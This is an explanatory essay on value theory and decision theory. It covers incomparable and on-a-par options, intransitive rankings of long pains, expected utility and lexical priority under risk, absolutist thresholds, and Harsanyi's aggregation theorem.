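Suppose you could become a clarinettist or a lawyer, and neither career would be better than the other. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in the 1980s that they may not be, adapting an argument that Ronald de Sousa had made about preferences in 1974. In a version with a small pay rise, the premises are:

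1. Neither the clarinet career nor the law career is better than the other.
2. The clarinet career with an extra $10 is better than the clarinet career without it.
3. The clarinet career with an extra $10 is not better than the law career.

If the clarinet and law careers were equally good, anything better than the clarinet career would also be better than the law career. Premise 3 rules this out, so the careers are not equally good. Since neither career is better, neither is at least as good as the other, and the ordering is incomplete.

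Moral choices can have the same structure. Suppose you can either save one stranger's life or save several others from going blind, and neither rescue seems better. Saving the stranger's umbrella as well would improve the first rescue slightly, but would hardly make it better than the second.

The argument may also rule out ordinary claims that two things are equally good. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) imagine a hiring committee whose chair says that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be pedantic to object that, if so, one more term of teaching would have made one CV better. They suggest that "equally good" often has a coarse meaning that ignores small differences, and that we switch to a finer meaning when someone draws attention to them.

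### Four explanations

Philosophers disagree about what is going on in these hard cases:

| Explanation | How the two careers compare | Is the ordering complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equally good, but we don't know which | Yes |
| Incomparability (Raz) | They do not compare at all | No |
| Parity (Chang) | They compare in a fourth way, "on a par" | No |
| Vagueness (Broome) | It is indeterminate which is better, or whether they are equally good | Perhaps, but it is indeterminate which complete ordering is correct |

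In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues that ignorance cannot explain every case. Suppose a cup of coffee and a cup of tea taste very different, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of.

Nobody has this kind of authority over which of two rescues is better. But Chang thinks careful study can still give us positive evidence that neither option is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. For example, an appointments committee might read everything two philosophers have written and conclude that neither is more talented.

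Chang's argument for parity compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose neither is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. Now imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse in one respect than the one before, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that such a small change in one respect cannot make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart is therefore comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, so there must be a fourth way for two things to compare, which Chang calls parity.

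Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument is probably a sorites, like the argument that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. If "comparable" is vague, many small changes could lead from comparable artists to incomparable ones without an obvious boundary.

According to *The small improvement argument* (2008), the small-improvement argument does not establish incomparability, because it cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better than". Perhaps the clarinet career is a borderline case of being better than the law career, just as a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of being bald. If so, the clarinet career is not definitely better, but we cannot infer that it is not better.

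Chang replies that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by flipping a coin, but not the question of which of two acts is morally better. People who disagree about the acts can give arguments. Dorr and colleagues answer that people can also argue about borderline cases of a "good career", and we would not settle those by flipping a coin either, yet "good career" is clearly vague. A long series of slightly improving careers can start with a bad one and end with a good one, but it seems wrong to say of any two neighbours that one is good and the other is not.

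Broome argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He relies on a "collapsing principle": if y is not better than x, and it is not determinately false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. He applies the same principle to other comparatives, and Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample using "heavier than". A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The principle implies that the statue is heavier than the bronze without the crown but lighter than the bronze with it. Only some of the crown would then be part of the statue, which is absurd.

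### The case for a complete ranking

Dorr and colleagues defend completeness without Broome's principle. They start from ordinary inferences. For example, if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. But if two papers could be incomparable, Taylor's might not be as good as Kyle's even though Kyle's isn't better.

They also argue that incomparability would spread too far. If the small-improvement argument works for one clarinet career, it should work for others. For any two clarinet careers that differ by $10, there should be some law career that we cannot rank against either. A chain of unranked pairs would then connect the best clarinet careers to the worst. But a good career is surely better than a career that isn't good, so if two careers are unranked, either both are good or neither is. Either all the careers in the chain would then be good, or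 none would be.

A defender of incomparability could say that the chain breaks exactly where careers stop being good. But similar arguments would require breaks where careers stop being very good, extremely good or among the best, which would leave little room for unranked pairs. It seems more natural to deny that every good career is better than every career that isn't good. Perhaps we cannot rank a career that is only just good against a very different one that only just fails to be good. Dorr and colleagues think the denied claim is obviously true. On their own view, a single cent can determine whether a law career is better than a clarinet career. They think this is no harder to accept than similar claims about other vague words.

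Even if Dorr and colleagues are right about the word "better", morality might permit more than one preference between two options. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines one thing as better than another if we are required to prefer it. If we may prefer either of two careers and are not required to be indifferent, then neither is better and they are not equally good. Dorr and colleagues object that we might be required either to prefer x to y or to be indifferent between them, without being required to do one rather than the other. On Rabinowicz's account, x would then be at least as good as y, and y would not be at least as good as x, but x would not be better. This is a problem for his definition, but it does not show that morality always requires a particular preference.

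### Several functions instead of one

No utility function can represent an incomplete ordering, because one of any two numbers is at least as high as the other. Neither the clarinet career nor the law career is at least as good as the other, but any numbers we gave them would imply that one is.

A set of functions can represent the ordering instead. In a multi-utility representation, one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it a number at least as high. Two functions are enough for the three careers:

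| Career | Function that favours creativity | Function that favours security |
|---|---|---|
| Clarinet | 10 | 4 |
| Clarinet with $10 more | 11 | 5 |
| Law | 7 | 8 |

Both functions rank the better-paid clarinet career above the original one, so it is better. Their rankings of the law career against each clarinet career differ, so those pairs are unranked. Raz could treat the functions as different ways of weighing creativity against security, none uniquely correct. Someone who favours the vagueness view could treat them as different ways to make "better" precise. We cannot use the functions to determine whether two unranked careers are on a par or incomparable, because the rankings differ in both cases.

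Every transitive ranking in which each outcome is at least as good as itself has a multi-utility representation. One such representation has a function for each outcome z, which gives 1 to every outcome at least as good as z and 0 to all others. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x gets 1 from every function that gives 1 to y. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for y gives 1 to y and 0 to x. The proof works for any number of outcomes, so even lexical priority over a continuum has a multi-utility representation, though it may need infinitely many functions.

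*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) uses a set of functions to describe each person who sometimes reserves judgment. Suppose some people think policy A is better than policy B, and everyone else reserves judgment. Nobody thinks B is at least as good as A, so Kurata and Nakamura propose that society should not think so either. They prove that, roughly, if society follows this rule, then whichever function we take from each person's set, society's set must include a weighted sum of those functions. Society therefore cannot reach a verdict by ignoring functions that everyone finds plausible.

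### A function that works in one direction

We can also keep a single function and ask less of it. A function f is a one-way representation if

- f(x) > f(y) whenever x is better than y, and
- f(x) = f(y) whenever x and y are equally good.

Adding the two columns for each career gives 14 for the clarinet, 16 for the clarinet with $10 more, and 15 for law. These totals are a one-way representation, because the only strict ranking is between the two clarinet careers and the better one has the higher number. They would still be a one-way representation if we changed the number for law to 0 or 100.

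We cannot recover the ranking from the function. If the two clarinet careers are assigned 14 and 16 and the law career 15, the law career might be better than the first and worse than the second, or we might be unable to rank it against either. Two outcomes with the same number may be equally good or unranked.

The function is still useful for making choices. If we choose an available option with the highest number, it is never worse than an available alternative, because a better alternative would have a higher number. If law gets 0, we choose the better-paid clarinet career, and if law gets 100, we choose law. Either way, we never choose the original clarinet career when the better-paid one is available.

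Gorno and Monteiro prove that if a transitive ranking has any one-way representation, then for each set of options it has one whose highest-scoring options in that set are exactly those that no other option in the set beats. However, different sets may need different functions. Neither law nor the original clarinet career beats the other, so a function that picks out both must give them the same number. The same is true of law and the better-paid clarinet career. A single function for both choices would therefore give the two clarinet careers the same number, but the better-paid one needs a higher number because it is better.

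### When a one-way representation exists

Gorno and Monteiro's main theorem applies to any ranking, including ones that are not transitive. It uses a condition called strong acyclicity. Suppose x₁ is at least as good as x₂, x₂ is at least as good as x₃, and so on until some xₙ is at least as good as x₁. Strong acyclicity requires each outcome in any such circle to be exactly as good as the next. Any ranking with a one-way representation must meet this condition, because the numbers never rise as we go round the circle. If one outcome were strictly better than the next, the numbers would fall at that step and could not return to their starting value.

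If there are countably many outcomes, strong acyclicity is also sufficient. In general, the theorem states that a ranking has a one-way representation if and only if it is strongly acyclic and meets a second condition, which generalizes Debreu's order-density condition. To check the second condition, we first add every comparison that follows from the ranking by transitivity. We may also add imaginary outcomes, as long as the ranking stays transitive and the original comparisons don't change. There must then be a countable collection of non-overlapping groups of outcomes such that:

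- If a member of one group is better than a member of another, no member of the second group is better than any member of the first. Within a group, no member is better than another.
- Whenever x is better than y, there is a group in which x is at least as good as some member and y is not better than any member.

Gorno and Monteiro call the second condition separability, but it is unrelated to separability across factors. When the ranking is complete and transitive, each group can be a single outcome, and the condition becomes Debreu's. It fails, for example, in the Basu–Mitra theorem about infinitely many generations.

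The theorem is useful when we know only some of a person's moral judgments, because it allows missing comparisons as long as the known ones do not form a circle with a strict step. But it excludes some rankings that seem natural. Suppose each cup of coffee in a series has one more grain of sugar than the last and tastes exactly as good, but the first cup tastes better than the thousandth. No one-way representation of this ranking exists, because it would have to give all the cups the same number and also give the first a higher number than the thousandth.

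### Unranked outcomes and separability

Whether a ranking is complete does not depend on whether factors interact. Chang discusses a rule that ranks two outcomes only if one is at least as good for everyone, which we might use if we could not compare different people's welfare. If two people have welfare levels of (10, 9) in one outcome and (9, 10) in another, the rule does not rank the outcomes. Yet the rule is separable, because when two outcomes differ only for some people, their ranking does not depend on how well off everyone else is.

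As Gorno and Monteiro note, the sum of the factors is a one-way representation of this kind of ranking. The sum gives 19 to both (10, 9) and (9, 10), although they are not equally good, and 20 to (12, 8), although it is unranked against both. We can recover the whole ranking from a multi-utility representation with one function for each person's welfare.

Conversely, a non-additive ordering can still rank every outcome without circles, as the Kantian ordering of virtue and happiness does.

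A circle can arise, however, if we treat unranked outcomes as if they were equally good. Hedden and Muñoz discuss a principle that calls one outcome better if it is better in one respect and not worse in any. They credit Caspar Hare with showing that it leads to a circle. Suppose three people can have the careers in the table:

| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Law | Clarinet with $10 more | Clarinet |
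| Bob | Clarinet | Law | Clarinet with $10 more |
| Cara | Clarinet with $10 more | Clarinet | Law |

The principle makes A better than B, because A is better for Cara and we cannot rank the two for Ann or Bob. Likewise, it makes B better than C because of Ann, and C better than A because of Bob. Hedden and Muñoz therefore reject the principle and keep Strong Pareto, which requires an outcome to be at least as good in every other respect. Strong Pareto does not apply to these outcomes. Anyone who is impartial between the three people should say the outcomes are equally good, since each contains the same three careers.

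### Long pains

Other arguments for circles do not depend on unranked outcomes. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that "better than" may not be transitive. They consider a long series of pains, each slightly milder than the last but lasting much longer.

Suppose the first pain in such a series is a year of agony with an intensity of 100, and each later pain is one point milder but lasts ten times as long. Each pain seems worse than the one before, because such slight relief cannot make up for ten times the duration. After 99 steps, the intensity is 1, like a mild headache, and the pain lasts 10⁹⁹ years. Yet many people think a year of agony is worse than a mild headache of any length. If all these judgments are correct, the ranking goes in a circle.

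Temkin's explanation is that how good an outcome is may depend on what we compare it with, because different factors can matter in different comparisons. When two pains are similar in intensity, the longer one may be worse. When one is agony and the other a mild headache, duration may not matter at all. A simple rule of this kind multiplies intensity by duration if the intensities are within 50 points of each other, and otherwise looks only at intensity:

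| Pain | Intensity | Years | Intensity × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agony | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Strong pain | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Mild pain | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |

The agony is better than the strong pain, because 100 is less than 600. The strong pain is better than the mild pain, because 600 is less than 2,000. But the mild pain is better than the agony, because the agony is 80 points more intense.

Not even a one-way representation can fit this ranking. It would have to give the agony a higher number than the strong pain, the strong pain a higher number than the mild one, and the mild pain a higher number than the agony, so the agony's number would have to be higher than itself. A multi-utility representation fails too, because any function that never gives the better of two pains a lower number must give all three the same number. We could still list which pain is better in each pair, but we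 could not work this out by giving each pain one number and comparing the numbers. If we had to choose one of the three, another would always be better.

### Ways to avoid the circle

The simplest reply is to accept that a long enough headache is worse than a year of agony. If the badness of a pain is its intensity times its duration, every step in the series holds and there is no circle. Defenders of this view can say that we cannot imagine 10⁹⁹ years, so our intuitions about such a headache are unreliable.

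Someone who trusts those intuitions can reject one of the steps instead. Suppose the badness of a pain with intensity I that lasts T years is

I × T/(1 + T).

The first four pains in the series then have badness of 50, 90, 97.03 and 96.90. The first two steps hold, but the third fails because a pain of intensity 97 always has a badness below 97, however long it lasts, so it is never as bad as 100 years at 98. The final headache has a badness of about 1, so the agony is much worse. This view has a utility function, minus the badness, but it is hard to believe that a difference of one point of intensity could outweigh any difference in duration.

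One step in the series also fails if pains above a certain intensity have lexical priority, meaning they always matter more than milder ones. It is the step that crosses this threshold.

It may be easier to reject a step if it is vague which one fails. Dorr and colleagues note that many philosophers make this reply. No step would definitely fail, so each would look acceptable by itself, as in the heap argument. But removing a grain of sand is a tiny change, while each step here makes a pain ten times as long, so we have a substantial reason to accept each step. A defender of incomparability or parity could instead say that at some step, neither pain is worse than the other, but they are not equally bad.

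Others hold that "better than" is transitive because of what it means. Dorr and colleagues point out that it sounds contradictory to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup isn't better than the dessert. We reason the same way with made-up words. If John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we can infer that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

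Some phrases only look like exceptions. Suppose the order from brightest to dimmest is Jupiter, Mars, Venus on one night; Mars, Venus, Jupiter on the next; and Venus, Jupiter, Mars on the third. Jupiter is then brighter than Mars on most nights, Mars is brighter than Venus on most nights, and Venus is brighter than Jupiter on most nights. This circle is possible because "brighter on most nights" depends on the number of nights, rather than on three fixed amounts of brightness.

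Temkin answers that views on which "better than" is not transitive are substantive positions in ethics. Dorr and colleagues agree that they are substantive, since people can have substantive disagreements even about logic, but think they are false. Even if they are right about the word "better", someone could restate Temkin's view in terms of which of two outcomes we ought to choose when only those two are available. If those verdicts go in a circle, no utility function can represent them.

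## What changes when outcomes are uncertain?

The rankings so far compare outcomes as if we could pick one and be sure of getting it, but we often choose without knowing what will happen. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagines Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which. She should prescribe A, although she knows one of the other drugs would do more good.

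Which drug is best depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns a utility of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to relief and −100 to death. Drug A, which brings relief, is then best, because B and C average 0 each. If relief were worth −50, the outcomes would be in the same order, but B and C would be better than A.

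When outcomes are uncertain, we need to rank gambles as well as outcomes. A gamble gives each of several outcomes a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A guaranteed outcome is a gamble in which that outcome has a probability of 1.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a ranking of gambles has an expected-utility form exactly when it is complete and transitive and satisfies independence and continuity.

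Suppose one gamble gives x with some probability and z otherwise, and another gives y with the same probability and z otherwise. Independence requires the first to be at least as good as the second exactly when x is at least as good as y. The idea is that if z happens, the two gambles turn out the same, and if it doesn't, we are left with x or y.

Continuity requires that if x is better than y and y is better than z, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y. A small enough risk of a terrible outcome can therefore be worth taking.

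With finitely many outcomes, the proof also tells us how to find the utilities:

1. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0.
2. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. Its utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble.
3. By independence, we can replace each outcome in any gamble with its matching gamble from step 2, and the whole stays exactly as good. Only the best and worst outcomes are now left, and the total probability of the best is the probability-weighted average of the utilities.
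4. A higher probability of the best outcome is better, so the gamble with the higher average is better.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. We can multiply all the utilities by a positive number and add a constant, but any other change would alter the ranking of some gambles if there are enough outcomes to compare.

### Adding over possibilities

Expected utility is a sum over possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. This doesn't require value to be additive within an outcome, because the utility of each outcome can come from any formula, including one with interactions between its parts.

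Suppose a Kantian thinks that being virtuous and unhappy is as good as a ⅔ chance of the best outcome (virtuous and happy) and a ⅓ chance of the worst (vicious and happy). They also think that being vicious and unhappy is as good as a ⅓ chance of the best and a ⅔ chance of the worst. The utilities are then 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, and multiplying them by 6 gives Brown's numbers, 6, 4, 2 and 0. Another Kantian might rank the outcomes in the same order but accept the gamble in place of virtuous unhappiness only if the chance of the best outcome were at least 90%. For that person, virtuous unhappiness is worth 5.4 on the same scale, so the numbers now depend on which risks a person thinks are worth taking, as well as on how they rank the outcomes.

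Now compare two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes:

| Possible outcomes | Utilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy, or vicious and unhappy | 6 or 2 | 4 |
| Virtuous and unhappy, or vicious and happy | 4 or 0 | 2 |

Both gambles give an even chance of virtue and an even chance of happiness. If utility were a sum of one term for virtue and one for happiness, the gambles would be equally good. The Kantian thinks the first is better because it gives happiness only together with virtue.

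This comparison also tests for interactions that changing the numerical scale could otherwise remove. The values of four outcomes, 1, 2, 3 and 6, became additive when we took logarithms. On the original scale, an even chance of 1 or 6 averages 3.5 and an even chance of 2 or 3 averages 2.5, but with logarithms the two gambles tie. An additive utility function can therefore represent how a view ranks outcomes that are certain, even when no additive function also represents how it ranks gambles.

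The utilities still don't have to measure how good the outcomes are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a total utilitarian could let utility be any increasing function of total welfare. Using the square root, for example, would favour safer acts without changing the ranking of outcomes that are certain.

### When no risk is small enough

Lexical priority is harder to represent once we include gambles. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the best, thousands of people benefit and we wrong nobody. In the middle one, nothing happens. In the worst, we kill an innocent person. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent this ranking. But suppose we must also avoid any chance of the worst outcome, however small, whatever we could gain. Let u(best), u(middle) and u(worst) be the utilities of these outcomes in an expected-utility representation.

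1. For every probability p above zero, the middle outcome is better than a gamble with a chance p of the worst and 1 − p of the best. So u(middle) > (1 − p)u(best) + p·u(worst).
2. Rearranging gives p × (u(best) − u(worst)) > u(best) − u(middle).
3. Now let p be (u(best) − u(middle)) / (u(best) − u(worst)), which lies between 0 and 1. The two sides of step 2 are then equal, which is a contradiction.

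Making the worst outcome extremely bad does not help. If the utilities are 1 for the good outcome, 0 for doing nothing and −999,999 for killing someone, a gamble with less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone is still better than doing nothing.

The view violates continuity, but it can satisfy independence. It might rank gambles with a lower chance of killing higher and break ties by the chance of the benefit. No utility function of any form can represent that ranking, because the chance of killing varies continuously and the proof about virtue and pleasure applies. We can still represent it with vectors by averaging each entry separately and comparing the averages in order.

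McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, prove that a transitive ranking of gambles that satisfies independence always has a vector-valued representation, even if the ranking is incomplete. They doubt that reason requires continuity. They say it is common to think that someone may rationally refuse an extra dollar if it comes with any risk, however small, of being tortured to death. But our ordinary choices suggest that we do accept tiny risks of death for minor benefits. For example, people cycle to the shop to save half an hour, although walking might be slightly safer.

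### Absolute prohibitions

Absolutists hold that some kinds of act, such as punishing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the consequences. But we can rarely be certain whether an act is of a forbidden kind. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) distinguishes three policies for such cases.

An absolutist could forbid every act that has any chance of being absolutely wrong. If breaking a promise is absolutely wrong, this would forbid everything, since any act might break a promise you have forgotten. Or the prohibition could apply only when we are certain that an act is wrong, but then it would hardly ever apply. The remaining option is to set a threshold of risk above which nothing can justify the act, while allowing good enough consequences to justify a risk below it.

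*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raises a problem for theories that apply an absolute prohibition only when the risk of violating it exceeds a threshold. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. Your moral theory tells you to shoot a skier who is acting deliberately but absolutely forbids shooting an innocent one. Suppose it permits a shot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10%, and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. You may then shoot either skier but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%. If you instead judge each shot separately, you may kill both with two bullets but not with one, because a single bullet that kills both carries the full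 15% risk.

One reply is to apply the threshold to everything you do rather than to single acts, so that the first shot uses up most of the permitted risk. Huemer objects that this would forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large society. Even if each defendant's chance of being innocent is tiny, millions of trials will almost certainly convict someone innocent. If we counted only the risks each person had taken, the standard of proof in a trial would depend on the trials its jurors had already served in.

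Aboodi, Borer and Enoch propose a separate threshold for each possible victim. You may then shoot both skiers, since neither has more than an 8% chance of being an innocent victim. Huemer replies with a soldier who has three ways to end a war, and we can again suppose a threshold of 10%:

| Tactic | Greatest risk to any innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot a man who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 |
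| Bomb 500 people who are either all non-combatants or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million non-combatants | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The proposal forbids the first tactic but allows the others if the benefits are large enough. This is hard to accept because the last tactic is certain to kill a million innocent people.

Restricting the prohibition to intentional harm does not avoid the problem either. You may be sure that you intend to harm a particular person but not know whether that person is innocent. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses ignoring sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. Ignoring them gives absolutists more usable advice, but they still have to decide whether to assess small risks one at a time or together.

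Another reply is to keep real-valued expected utility. Suppose killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000, while the utility of saving lives rises towards 100 but never reaches it. Then no number of lives saved can justify killing an innocent person for certain. But saving enough lives can justify any risk of doing so below 10%, since a 10% chance of −1,000 lowers expected utility by 100. The earlier formula for rights violations and welfare works the same way, giving violations absolute priority when outcomes are certain. The proof above shows that any such formula must allow some small risks of a violation.

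The ceiling creates its own problem. If saving n lives is worth 100n/(n + 1), saving 999 people for certain is worth 99.9, while a 99% chance of saving any larger number, even a trillion, is worth less than 99. The view therefore implies that we should save the 999, which many people would find too cautious.

Huemer prefers to give up absolute priority. If a certain violation of a duty counts against an act with finite weight W, a probability p of violating it counts with weight pW. A duty can still be very weighty on this view. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar also argues that the central ideas of simple decision theory should not put deontologists off.

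Some deontologists think that imposing a risk can be wrong in itself. If you recklessly endanger someone, you may have wronged that person even if no harm results. Your act would then be worse than one that endangered nobody. But if we describe both outcomes simply as "no harm", we cannot give them different utilities.

### Tossing a coin for a kidney

The economist Peter Diamond raised a related problem in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob need the same kidney and have equally strong claims to it. The outcome is equally good whichever of them gets it, but tossing a coin seems better than simply giving it to either of them, because the toss gives both a fair chance.

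Expected utility cannot represent this judgment if outcomes record only who gets the kidney. If both outcomes have utility c, the coin toss has expected utility ½c + ½c = c, so it is no better than giving the kidney to either person outright. The judgment also violates independence, which lets us replace "Bob gets it" with the equally good "Ann gets it" in one half of the gamble without changing the gamble's value. Since Ann then gets the kidney either way, the coin toss must be just as good as giving it to her for certain.

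A function on gambles can still represent Diamond's ranking. One such function adds the square roots of Ann's and Bob's chances of getting the kidney. Giving it to either person for certain scores 1, and the coin toss scores √½ + √½, or about 1.41. The more evenly a lottery for the kidney divides the chances, the higher it scores. The two possibilities affect each other's contribution to the score, much as virtue and happiness do within a single outcome, so the score is not an ordinary average of outcome utilities.

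Defenders of expected utility reply that unfairness is part of the outcome. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" is better than "Ann gets the kidney because the doctor picked her". If the first is worth 1.2 and the second 1, and the same holds for Bob, the coin toss averages 1.2.

This reply explains why the toss seems better, but it makes the theorem harder to apply. The theorem requires a ranking of every gamble over the outcomes, including one in which Ann is certain to get the kidney after a fair toss. That gamble is impossible, because a fair toss must give Bob a chance of winning. A defender of the reply has to either accept comparisons with impossible gambles or use a version of the theory that does not need them.

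### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi used expected utility in 1955 to argue for additivity across people. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the argument in terms of betterness. It concerns gambles over finitely many outcomes with a fixed, finite population, and it has three premises:

1. The ranking of gambles as better or worse overall has an expected-utility form.
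2. For each person, so does the ranking of gambles as better or worse for that person.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto principle applied to gambles.

It follows that we can scale each person's utilities so that overall utility is their sum.

The reason is easiest to see with two people, each of whom can have a utility of 0 or 1. Write v(a, b) for the overall utility when Ann has a and Bob has b. Compare an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0) with an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of getting 1, and so does Bob. The gambles are equally good for each of them, so by Pareto they are equally good overall:

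½v(1, 1) + ½v(0, 0) = ½v(1, 0) + ½v(0, 1).

Therefore v(1, 1) − v(0, 1) = v(1, 0) − v(0, 0). Ann's gain adds the same amount whether Bob has 1 or 0, so there is no interaction.

This is the same comparison that revealed an interaction between virtue and happiness. The Kantian could prefer one gamble because no principle requires that only the separate chances of virtue and happiness matter. Under the Pareto principle, however, only Ann's and Bob's separate prospects matter.

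*Harsanyi's trick* contrasts Harsanyi's argument with Debreu's, which derives additivity from separability. Harsanyi's argument needs only two people and two levels of welfare, because probabilities provide the fine gradations that Debreu's theorem requires of the factors.

Egalitarians can reject the third premise. In the first gamble, Ann and Bob always end up equal, but in the second, one always ends up worse off. A rank-weighted view that counts the lower utility twice and the higher one once gives (1, 1) a value of 3, (0, 0) a value of 0, and each unequal outcome a value of 1. The first gamble then has an average value of 1.5 and the second has an average value of 1, although neither gamble is better for anyone. Greaves accepts that valuing equality for its own sake gives a principled reason to reject this form of Pareto. Diamond's case instead challenges the first premise, since it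 suggests that the overall ranking should violate independence.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the Pareto principle nearly holds, overall utility is still approximately a weighted sum of individual utilities.

The argument also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of rain and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. Ann bets on rain and Bob bets against it, and the winner gains 5 units of welfare while the loser loses 6. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.8, so the bet seems better by the Pareto principle, even though their total welfare is certain to fall by 1. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend from known risks to this kind of uncertainty. We then have to choose between respecting what everyone prefers in advance and judging the bet by its possible results.

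### What are we adding?

Harsanyi thought the theorem supported utilitarianism, but utilitarians add up wellbeing, while the theorem adds up utilities that represent how each person ranks gambles. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not shown that these utilities are the same as wellbeing. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen thought the result was "primarily a representation theorem".

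Suppose one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when the expected square root of that person's welfare is higher. If we give everyone equal weight, Harsanyi's theorem implies that we should add up the square roots. This is one of the formulas for the Priority View, and it satisfies all of the theorem's three premises. We therefore cannot use the theorem to decide whether to be utilitarians or prioritarians unless we also know how to measure welfare.

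Weymark (2005) explains in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that the criticism relies on the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal. If no gamble has a negative expected utility, squaring every gamble's expected utility keeps the gambles in the same order. The theorem shows that expected utilities can represent the ranking, but we need a further argument to show that they measure amounts of wellbeing.

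Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether there was a measure of wellbeing independent of gambles. She argues that before decision theory, words like "wellbeing" were too imprecise to determine exactly how to compare the sizes of benefits within a life. Harsanyi could then use gambles to make the idea precise and ask whether utilitarianism is true on that scale. On this view, the disagreement with Sen and Weymark is mostly about words.

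Her defence is strongest against someone who can measure benefits only through gambles. If we can say that one pain is twice as bad as another because it lasts twice as long, it is a substantive question whether avoiding it is worth twice the risk. But anyone who thinks no measure exists apart from gambles also has to give up the usual way of stating the Priority View, which relies on such a measure.

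### Without continuity or completeness

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, show that addition can survive without continuity or completeness. Their result leaves room for absolute priorities and incomparable goods, which Harsanyi's argument may seem to exclude because expected-utility form requires both conditions. They keep independence and Pareto, and replace real numbers with vectors. They also add a condition for unranked options: if x is at least as good as y for everyone except one person, for whom the two are unranked, then x is not at least as good as y overall.

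In their example, a unit of fame is worth (⅔, ⅓, 0), a unit of love (⅓, ⅔, 0) and a unit of money (0, 0, 1). One vector ranks above another if it is at least as high in both of the first two entries and higher in one of them. If the first two entries are equal, the vector with the higher third entry ranks above the other, so money only breaks ties. A unit of fame and a unit of love are therefore unranked, but two units of fame are better than one of love.

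Suppose these vectors apply to both Ann and Bob and count equally. If one gets fame and the other gets love, the total is (1, 1, 0), regardless of who gets which. If both get fame, the total is (4/3, 2/3, 0), which we cannot rank against (1, 1, 0). The view is additive across people even though it is neither complete nor continuous. With infinitely many people, overall utility still splits into a part for any finite group and a part for everyone else, though it may not literally be a sum of everyone's utilities.

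Dropping completeness also gives a reason to drop continuity. In their work on vectors, McCarthy and colleagues consider two natural continuity conditions that, together with independence, imply completeness. So anyone who thinks some gambles are unranked must reject either independence or at least one of the continuity conditions.

*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) drops independence too. It starts with a single ranking of prospects, which are gambles over how well one person's life goes, and uses the same ranking for everyone. It then assumes three conditions. Two gambles are equally good overall if each person has the same prospect in both. When everyone is certain to end up equally well off, the overall ranking agrees with the ranking of prospects. Exchanging people's positions in any part of a gamble makes no difference to how good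 it is overall. Given these conditions, we must rank gambles by the prospect of someone who has an equal chance of being each person.

Suppose we rank distributions of welfare by treating each as an equal chance of being any of the people in it. If our ranking of prospects satisfies independence, the resulting ranking of distributions is additive, though the utilities may have to be vectors. Leximin is an example. We get it by comparing prospects at the lowest level of welfare where their probabilities differ and preferring the one with the lower probability there. Two people at 1 count as a certainty of 1, while one person at 0 and another at 100 count as an even chance of 0 or 100. The first is better because it has no chance of 0. Each person's utility is a vector with an entry for each level of welfare, and adding these vectors counts the people at each level.

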